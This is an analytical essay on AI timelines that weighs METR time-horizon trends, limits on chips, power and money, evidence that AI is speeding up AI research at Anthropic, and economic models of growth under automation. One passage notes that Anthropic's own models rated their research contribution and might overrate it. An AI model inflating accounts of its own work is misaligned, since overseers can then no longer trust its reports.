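The three forecasters nearly agree on the earliest plausible date but disagree far more about what happens if the trend breaks. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 90% dates are 40 years apart.

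These dates all depend on companies going as fast as they can. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast earlier again, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. But the same month, Anthropic delayed training its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). An unconditional forecast would have to be later to allow for such delays.

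### Chips, power, money and data

A trend in capabilities depends on inputs that also have to keep growing. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Time horizons have grown faster than that since 2024, so better training methods must also have contributed. Companies may also have moved more of their computing to the kinds of training that improve coding.

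Electricity could slow the growth in chips before 2030. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects them to use about 1,000 by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). AI facilities would then use roughly 390 terawatt-hours more than in 2025.

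Suppose chips do 40% more computing per unit of electricity each year. If AI computing grows 2.5-fold a year, its electricity use then grows about 1.8-fold a year, or 18-fold in five years. The 390 extra terawatt-hours the IEA expects would cover that only if AI facilities used no more than about 23 terawatt-hours in 2025, under 5% of the data-centre total, and they almost certainly used more. So if the IEA is right about electricity, growth in AI computing has to slow before 2030. Developers might find more power than the IEA expects, but the agency also lists shortages of chip packaging, memory and electrical equipment.

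Money could run short sooner. Anthropic has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to the Fortune report on its third quarter. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Both companies need either much more revenue or investors willing to keep waiting for it.

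Revenue growth has recently become less reliable. In April, Kokotajlo and his co-authors noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue was still growing tenfold a year. By the third quarter the rate was closer to fivefold. OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly flat through October and November, at about $50 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Two months is a short time, but the revenue method deserves somewhat less weight than it did in August.

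Data is harder to project. Companies can train a model on checkable tasks such as coding and mathematics by letting it try many times and rewarding the attempts that work, a method called reinforcement learning, and they can generate more of these tasks as needed. Data is scarcest for the work on which AI is already weakest, such as choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good.

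A limit on inputs usually lengthens the doubling time instead of stopping progress. For instance, if chips supply half the growth in effective compute and their growth rate halves, total growth falls by a quarter. The doubling time then rises from four months to 5.3, which delays the point at which the worked projection reaches a working year from mid-2029 to mid-2030.

### Whether the trend will bend

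So far the trend has accelerated. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

One argument for expecting the trend to keep bending upward is that someone who can manage a six-month project can usually manage a year-long one, since the longer project needs few extra skills. If AI acquires the skills to manage long projects, its time horizon could go from months to years very quickly. The opposite argument is that companies got a one-off boost by spending heavily on reinforcement learning, and that the boost will fade once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing. METR originally reported that a steady exponential fitted the data to March 2025 better than a straight line or a curve that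 reaches infinity at a finite date.

The choice of units also affects the shape of the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. It found that, for AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take 30. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

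This weakens the case for extrapolating from the years when AI was crossing that easy stretch. It doesn't explain the recent speed-up, because 50% horizons were already longer than 30 minutes when GPT-5 came out. The slowdown that sceptics expected also didn't arrive in 2026. It is less clear how much the trend has accelerated, because the interval for Opus 4.6 alone covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the four-month pace.

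### Whether benchmark tasks resemble jobs

METR rejects the idea that its graph shows AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, though people often post it to suggest this, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and time horizons in other fields may be many times longer or shorter. The tasks come with complete instructions, so the human times are closer to those of a new freelancer than to those of an employee who knows the project. The tasks also have results that a computer can check, and AI agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged their work as a whole.

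Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmark results and real work using data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. He found that the 80%-success horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times longer than the same models' horizons on OpenAI's real work, and 41 times longer than on Google's.

A fixed 33-fold gap only delays the forecast by about 20 months, the time needed for roughly five doublings at four months each. It matters much more whether the horizon on real work grows as fast as the one on the benchmark. Naam argues that it doesn't, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

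However, OpenAI also estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5, the length of task the agents could complete at a given success rate doubled nearly twice in those seven months, about as fast as METR's trend. This is only a rough check, because staff may have given the agents different tasks by October.

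Both findings could be true if AI is learning to do longer tasks without becoming much more dependable. Some of the tasks may also be vague or impossible. If a fifth of them are impossible, no AI can reach 80% on any length of task. I'd therefore trust the 50% figures more, though even there METR's working week is more than ten times OpenAI's two to four hours.

The gap is widest where the work needs judgement. In its November tests, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and that none met the standard Epoch expects of an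 employee.

These results make METR's trend a better guide to automated coding than to AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. They also make it harder to choose a threshold, because AI that can complete longer checkable tasks may still lack the judgement that an automated researcher or manager would need.

### Erdil and Barnett on ordinary competence

In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, recorded a long conversation about why their forecasts differed so much. They compared when they expected economic growth to exceed 5% a year for a couple of years. Erdil's median was about 35 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

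Despite their different numbers, both thought that most of AI's economic value would come from ordinary work and that brilliant AI scientists would matter less. Mathematicians earn a tiny share of national income, and even if technology depends on mathematics, it also depends on hundreds of other things. Erdil therefore paid little attention to AI's rapid progress in mathematics and programming. He wanted to see agency, meaning the ability to carry out a plan and change it when circumstances change.

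Erdil expected agency to be hard for AI because of how human abilities evolved. His argument is related to Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy are often hard for machines. Computers needed roughly 100,000 times more computing power, counting software improvements, to go from the level of a decent club chess player to that of a world champion. People's brains differ far less than that, so Erdil inferred that evolution had never optimised them for chess. People differ much less in how well they pick up objects or run a day's errands than in how well they play chess. He took this as a sign that evolution had heavily optimised those everyday abilities, which would make them hard for machines to match.

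The argument is clever, but it is a weak basis for predicting a date. Almost everybody can hold a conversation, yet language models learned to do so long before they could do research mathematics. Erdil himself said the rule had exceptions.

His other argument was that there was no trend in agency to extrapolate. In early 2025 Claude took about 72 hours to get out of one cave in the video game Pokémon Red, although its training data included many guides to the game. Barnett had also seen an AI agent get stuck in loops on simple websites, but he expected researchers to fix such failures within years. He argued that AI had struggled with games, language and mathematics until somebody found a method for each that worked at scale, and that agency might be next. Erdil replied that those successes had depended on an enormous increase in computing that companies couldn't repeat by 2030, and that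 solving one problem tends to reveal others.

Events in 2026 favoured Barnett on computer-based work. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, so it tests fairly directly what Claude lacked in Pokémon. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, people could solve every game, but the best models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The agents that finish week-long software tasks also have to notice when a plan has failed and try another.

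Erdil said he learned more from revenue than from any benchmark. In 2023 he guessed that the leading laboratories might take in $30 billion to $100 billion a year after a decade. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $108 billion a year, so revenue passed his range several years early. His 2025 median estimate of about 30 years until AI could do any remote job now looks too long. But AI's failures of judgement at METR and Epoch AI still support his view that solving one problem exposes the next.

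Forecasts about robots need separate evidence, because METR's tasks all take place on a computer and its doubling time can't be used to date when machines will be able to do physical work. Barnett suggested testing whether a machine could assemble IKEA furniture, which most people can do and which requires handling many loose parts in an unpredictable order. A forecaster can leave robots out when predicting the automation of office work, but anyone predicting economic growth of 15% or 30% a year has to decide how much of the economy could grow that fast while people still did the physical work.

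## Judging whether AI will speed up AI research

Extrapolating from past years means assuming that people will keep improving AI at about the same pace. In the forecasts with the earliest dates, the pace rises because AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI and better systems can do more of it. If this effect is strong, several years of ordinary progress could happen in one.

### The condition for acceleration

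Suppose AI has taken over all the research at an AI company, and the company gets no new chips. Its software can still improve, so that the same chips do more useful work. Let *Q* be the quality of the software and *E* all the research effort the company has put in so far. A common model is:

*Q* ∝ *E*^*r*

Each doubling of total effort then yields *r* doublings of quality. It follows that each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, because researchers find the easier improvements first. But doubling the quality also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The time per doubling therefore changes at each step by a factor of:

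2^(1/*r*) / 2

If *r* is above 1, this factor is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last, while an *r* below 1 makes each doubling take longer. With *r* at 1.4, a doubling takes 1.64 times as much work as the previous one, and a workforce twice as large finishes it in 0.82 times as long. With *r* at 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much work and 1.35 times as long. Both cases in the table start with a doubling that takes a year.

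| Doubling of software quality | Months, if *r* = 1.4 | Months, if *r* = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Third | 8.1 | 21.7 |
| Fourth | 6.6 | 29.3 |
| Fifth | 5.4 | 39.4 |
| All five | 42 | 119 |

A 32-fold improvement takes three and a half years on the faster curve and almost ten on the slower one. Taken literally, the faster curve reaches infinity after 67 months, so some limit the model leaves out would have to stop it. The slower curve never stops rising, and new chips would speed it up.

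The table also assumes that research needs nothing except researchers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. If a doubling of quality gives *a* doublings of labour, and a doubling of labour gives *b* doublings of effort, the condition for acceleration becomes:

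*a* × *b* × *r* > 1

The table sets *a* and *b* to 1. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested that *b* is about 0.55, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Multiplying an *r* of 1.4 by 0.55 gives 0.77, so the loop fades. It would still accelerate if *a* were above 1.3, which is possible because better software could make each AI researcher smarter as well as cheaper to run.

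Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to say whether their product is above or below 1. Davidson thinks it "still could go either way". He also expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even if the loop doesn't accelerate after that, so a forecaster can expect a large speed-up without expecting an explosion.

### Code, workers and progress

Claude wrote over 90% of the code that Anthropic's staff contributed in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Tom's Hardware had reported over 80% earlier that year. The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much faster people work. A programmer who dictates every line to an AI and checks it could reach 100% without saving any time. Even if everyone at a company works twice as fast, its models may not improve twice as fast, because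 progress also depends on computing power and on how hard the remaining problems are.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out how these quantities might be related. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. On a standard economic model, the speed-up of each worker is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Greenblatt's formula for research combines labour and computing:

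research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Raising 2.8 to the power 0.55 gives an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times. So eight times as much code produces less than twice the progress, even if the code is good.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the eightfold figure as "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the new code is work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI also wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task. Kwa calculates that a similar excess at Anthropic would cut the worker speed-up to about 2, though his own central estimate was 2.5.

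Kwa's result of 2.8 hardly depends on whether extra code can stand in for other research work, but that happens to be true only because the increase in code was about eightfold. By the third quarter, code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to the same Infobae report. With that figure, Kwa's equations give a worker speed-up anywhere from under 4 to over 12 for the same range of assumptions. Code counts are therefore much less useful for estimating the speed-up now than they were in the spring.

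OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, which is closer to a measure of research. If a researcher handed over every task the agents could complete and spent no time checking the results, the other 54% would still take 54% of the time, so the work could go at most about 1.9 times as fast. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with such measures.

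In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so a model that overrates its contribution would inflate the result. The growth is still striking, but two data points can support very different forecasts. A straight line through them reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped logistic curve passes 90% by February 2027.

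Employees' own estimates are higher than any of these and less reliable. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. In METR's (2026) survey of engineers and researchers, the median estimate was a 3-fold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. People can even be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all. In METR's trial of early 2025, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

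METR's repeat of that trial had the selection problem described above. METR (2026) adds that some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to time any one task. Other developers refused to work without AI, which is some evidence that it helps a lot, though it doesn't show how much.

METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

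### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

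METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also drew on other evidence and judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

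The data included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, followed by growth at the old rate. The newer internal models make lasting faster growth more likely.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out some of the largest uncertainties. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the later rise look too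 steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought the biggest factor was hiring. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used for training.

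AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI's contribution to research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People invented that method, and a similar invention could lift a benchmark trend for a year and look much like AI speeding up its own development.

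Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders can therefore partly check the ratio of 1.9, but they have to take the 80% on trust. There are some reasons to trust it. METR took no payment from Anthropic and kept control of its conclusions. By Mowshowitz's account, its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, was also doubtful before METR's report. He judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress very much.

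Anthropic's account was similar but more cautious. In August it said that AI had significantly sped up research but had not yet doubled its pace (Benzinga, 2026). Brinsa adds that the unpublished version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, with the caveat that the true figure might be higher.

On this evidence, AI seems to be speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of between 1.3 and 2. Even the lower end would be faster than most forecasters expected for 2026. It is less clear that this range applies to the whole industry, since the estimate for all developers together is 1.4.

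### The AI Futures Project's update

Five days after METR published, Lifland and colleagues released their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

They took METR's figures to imply that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. METR's figure was 1.9, and 1 plus 80% of the remaining 0.9 is 1.72. A speed-up of that size put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their own model had also forecast this badly. In August, it gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

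They then estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of employees' self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much extra speed-up each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
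| Tom Davidson's simple model, if the loop accelerates on software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The alternative dates in the first row depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. Those in the fourth depend on whether AI was already speeding up research a year earlier. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Like the forecast for 2027, this assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, although they call for a pause.

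As in August, the methods overlap. Most depend on about a year of data from one company, and METR's report influenced the authors more than any other evidence. If the acceleration at Anthropic was partly a one-off, several dates move later together.

The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. It comes from running the old model and keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate of 1.7. Those runs were at the extreme end of the model's results, which had a probability of 4% or less. The filter also treats 1.7 as certain, though METR would not have been surprised by an overall ratio of 1.3.

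A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting a ratio near 2 if AI's true contribution was at least 1.7, and a 15% chance if it was smaller. After seeing that report, someone who had put the chance of a contribution of at least 1.7 at 4% should raise it to 0.04 × 0.6 / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.15), or about 14%. The forecasters could reasonably answer that the old model was wrong, so nobody should start at 4%, but then its runs are also a poor basis for a date. Adding a second requirement, that the speed-up had been only 1.2 in May, moved the model's date later.

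The simpler extrapolations don't have this problem. If the recent pace continues, they support a date of 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher, so someone who expected one in the 2030s should move their forecast much earlier.

### Computing for experiments

Economists often object that automated researchers will run out of computing power to test their ideas. If a company had a million of them but the same chips as before, their experiments would have to wait in a very long queue.

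Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how large a speed-up in labour METR's result would require. A model's capabilities depend on training computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If training computing grows no faster than before, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, or three times as fast if it used to supply half the progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times.

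She then raises the figure to perhaps 10, because later improvements take more work to find, and notes that it fits well with the 12 from Anthropic's staff polls. This match is weak support because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and her own range is wide.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes a different step. If AI made each researcher more productive, Anthropic had good reason to give them more computing for experiments too. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing used to *train* models, which is separate from the computing used for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, labour accounts for 55% of the gain when labour and experimental computing rise together. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, and Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share at under half.

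This affects the forecast because better software produces more AI labour on the chips the company already has, while it has to buy any additional chips. An acceleration that depends on moving chips into research will end when there are no more to move. Davidson argues that because only labour had accelerated, METR's result rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, on which faster growth in labour achieves almost nothing unless computing speeds up too. If computing for experiments also accelerated, the result rules out much less. However, Tadepalli's argument rests on Anthropic's incentives rather than its accounts, and the details about bottlenecks that might settle the question are redacted.

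Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This supports forecasts for 2027 more than forecasts for 2030, because Davidson considers it most plausible that computing would become the limit somewhat later. New chips would ease that limit. If computing triples every year, as Kwa assumes, that alone would raise research input about 1.6-fold a year under Greenblatt's formula. But the electricity and money needed for those chips may run short before 2030.

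### Whether a faster pace can last

Because ideas get harder to find, AI has to speed researchers up by more each year just to hold progress at its new pace. Suppose software quality used to double once a year and now doubles twice a year. In the *r* model, with *r* at 1.4, research effort previously had to grow 1.64-fold a year and now has to grow 2.7-fold. If the company still hires people at the old rate, AI's contribution has to grow by the remaining factor of 1.64 every year. With *r* at 0.7, AI's contribution has to grow 2.7-fold every year.

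Anthropic's pace during 2027 will therefore help show whether *r* is above 1. If its staff get much better AI help but its models improve no faster than in 2026, the returns to research are probably low. If progress speeds up again without a surge in computing power, the case for an *r* above 1 becomes much stronger. A single year of progress at twice the old rate is consistent with both low returns and an *r* above 1.

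### Choosing what to try

Research also involves deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill that AI researchers call research taste. Benchmarks made of well-specified tasks largely fail to measure this skill, because someone has already chosen the question. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such contributions. OpenAI says that its people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

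The filtered runs behind the February 2027 date assume much more. In the median run, AI had the research taste of the AI company's median researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's November tests, in which its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Unreleased models may have better judgement than the public ones METR tested, but it would have to be much better to fit that assumption.

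Taste in choosing experiments may matter less when AI makes them quick to implement, because someone who can test fifty ideas doesn't need to guess which five are best. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. But each experiment uses computing power, so a company that replaces judgement with trial and error will run short of chips sooner.

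A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is therefore a serious possibility, but 2027 is hard to defend as the central forecast. AI would have to go from leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research, by the company's estimate, to outperforming the best human researchers within sixteen months, and taste is the part of the job with the least evidence of rapid progress. A median of 2028 or 2029 would still give serious weight to METR's estimate while allowing some time for AI's taste to catch up with its coding.

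## Working out what capable AI would do to economic growth

Very capable AI would affect output only through the work people gave it. Economists who assume such AI have still published estimates ranging from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to infinite output within decades. The estimates differ mainly in how much work AI takes over, how much cheaper that work becomes, and how much the remaining work limits total output.

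### Counting tasks and savings

The best-known low estimate comes from a single multiplication. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, put the gain in total factor productivity at:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds for small changes. If bookkeeping takes up 2% of all spending and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce what it did before for 0.2% less.

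Acemoglu assumed that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by pay, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. In early experiments, AI had cut labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour was a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving on those tasks was about 15.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives an average saving of 0.71% across all tasks.

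Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) stressed, when the first draft appeared, that Acemoglu's estimated gain was for the whole decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then cut the ten-year estimate to under 0.55%, because the experiments had used tasks with clear measures of success, which much real work lacks.

Later AI has made some of these inputs out of date. The 20% came from ratings of what language models could do in 2023. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate that by mid-2026 people were using AI on tasks that make up 14% of the economy's work, and they consider up to 50% possible by 2030. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where a firm had to pay for a custom system for each use. A general-purpose agent avoids most of that cost.

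The 27% saving has held up better. Korinek and colleagues start from gains that cut the cost of a task by 26% to 36%. They also cite an estimate, based on people's conversations with Claude, that implies a cut of about 80%, but don't rely on it.

Korinek and colleagues estimate that people use AI about one time in ten on the tasks where they use it at all. By that estimate, AI was involved in about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026, still below the 4.6% that Acemoglu assumed for the end of the decade he forecast.

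The same method can produce much larger estimates. Korinek and colleagues use nearly the same formula, and for 2030 it gives 0.7% with their most cautious inputs, which is Acemoglu's figure reached in about half the time, and 14% with their most aggressive. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept Acemoglu's framework but changed some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his annual figure.

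### Why the remaining tasks matter

Hulten's theorem fails for large changes because inputs that become cheaper take up a shrinking share of spending. How fast the share shrinks depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily the economy switches to an input when its relative price falls. At a σ of 0.5, a 10% fall in relative price raises relative use by only about 5%.

Suppose output needs two kinds of task, with equal weights and a σ of 0.5:

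output = 1 / (½ × 1/*X*₁ + ½ × 1/*X*₂)

If *X*₁ and *X*₂ both start at 1, output is 1. If AI then supplies *X*₁ without limit, the *X*₁ term falls to zero and output rises to 1/½, or 2, so making half the tasks unlimited only doubles output. If the unlimited tasks have a weight of nine tenths, output rises tenfold, to 1/0.1.

These results assume that the people who used to do the automated tasks now do nothing. If they all move to the remaining half of the tasks, *X*₂ doubles and output reaches 4. If nine-tenths of the tasks are automated and everyone moves to the last tenth, output rises a hundredfold.

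| Share of tasks made unlimited | σ = 0.5, workers stay put | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay put | σ = 0.3, workers move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Half | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| Nine tenths | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |

The columns in which workers change jobs are optimistic, because they are calculated as if an accountant could immediately become an electrician and have the necessary tools.

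The same limit applies to finite improvements. If AI supplies ten times as much *X*₁, output rises by 82%, and spending on *X*₁ falls from half of the total to 9%. Another tenfold increase adds only 9% more output. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. He noticed that work whose productivity hardly improves, such as teaching or live music, takes up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper.

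Charles Jones of Stanford calls the slow tasks weak links. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) summarises Jones's case. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so making all of it free would raise output only modestly. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth has stayed near 2% a year. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links have been automated.

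Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turned this into projections for specific years. They estimated how fast machines had taken over tasks in the United States since 1950, then projected the trend forward under two assumptions. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this second scenario, income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

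Neither projection is a good forecast for 2030. The fast one starts at 4.2% growth, about twice the actual rate. Both depend on a history of automation that Jones and Tonetti built by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period. They call this measurement "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT's answers indicated, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

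Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about growth to weak links. But people can accept weak links and still disagree about how soon AI will remove them. By 2026, Jones's fastest scenario had growth reaching 13% in 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% instead, mainly because its author expects automation to come earlier.

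The value of σ is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, but published estimates fall on both sides of 1. If σ is 1 or more, there is no bottleneck, and an unlimited supply of a single task would make output unlimited. That seems implausible for food or housing, so a value below 1 seems right for the economy as a whole. But firms and customers can adapt more over twenty years than over two, so the constraint probably loosens with time.

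Weak links limit how much output can rise, but the growth bet also depends on how quickly it rises. With σ at 0.5 and workers free to move, fully automating a fraction *x* of the remaining human tasks multiplies output by 1/(1 − *x*)². A 15% rise in one year therefore requires AI to take over about 7% of the remaining tasks, or 9% if σ is 0.3. This assumes that displaced workers find new jobs at once and capital is plentiful, so the real requirement is higher. Even so, weak links alone rule out a year of explosive growth only if automation is gradual.

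### When machines can build more machines

The weak-links argument also depends on some tasks remaining with people. Jones and Tonetti suggest that these could include calming a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. New kinds of work may also appear, as they have in the past. But Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities. Machines that matched all of these abilities could do the new tasks too.

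The economy would then work differently. At present a country can invest in more machines but can't manufacture more workers, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. If machines can do everything workers do, output is simply *A* × *K*, where *K* is the amount of capital and *A* is how much a unit of capital produces in a year. The economy then grows at a rate of:

growth = share of output invested × *A* − rate at which capital wears out

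This doesn't guarantee fast growth. American capital is worth about 3.5 years of output, which makes *A* about 0.29. If the country invests 20% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year, growth is under 1%. To reach 15%, *A* has to be 1, meaning a machine must produce output worth its own cost every year. So growth depends on how much the artificial workers cost.

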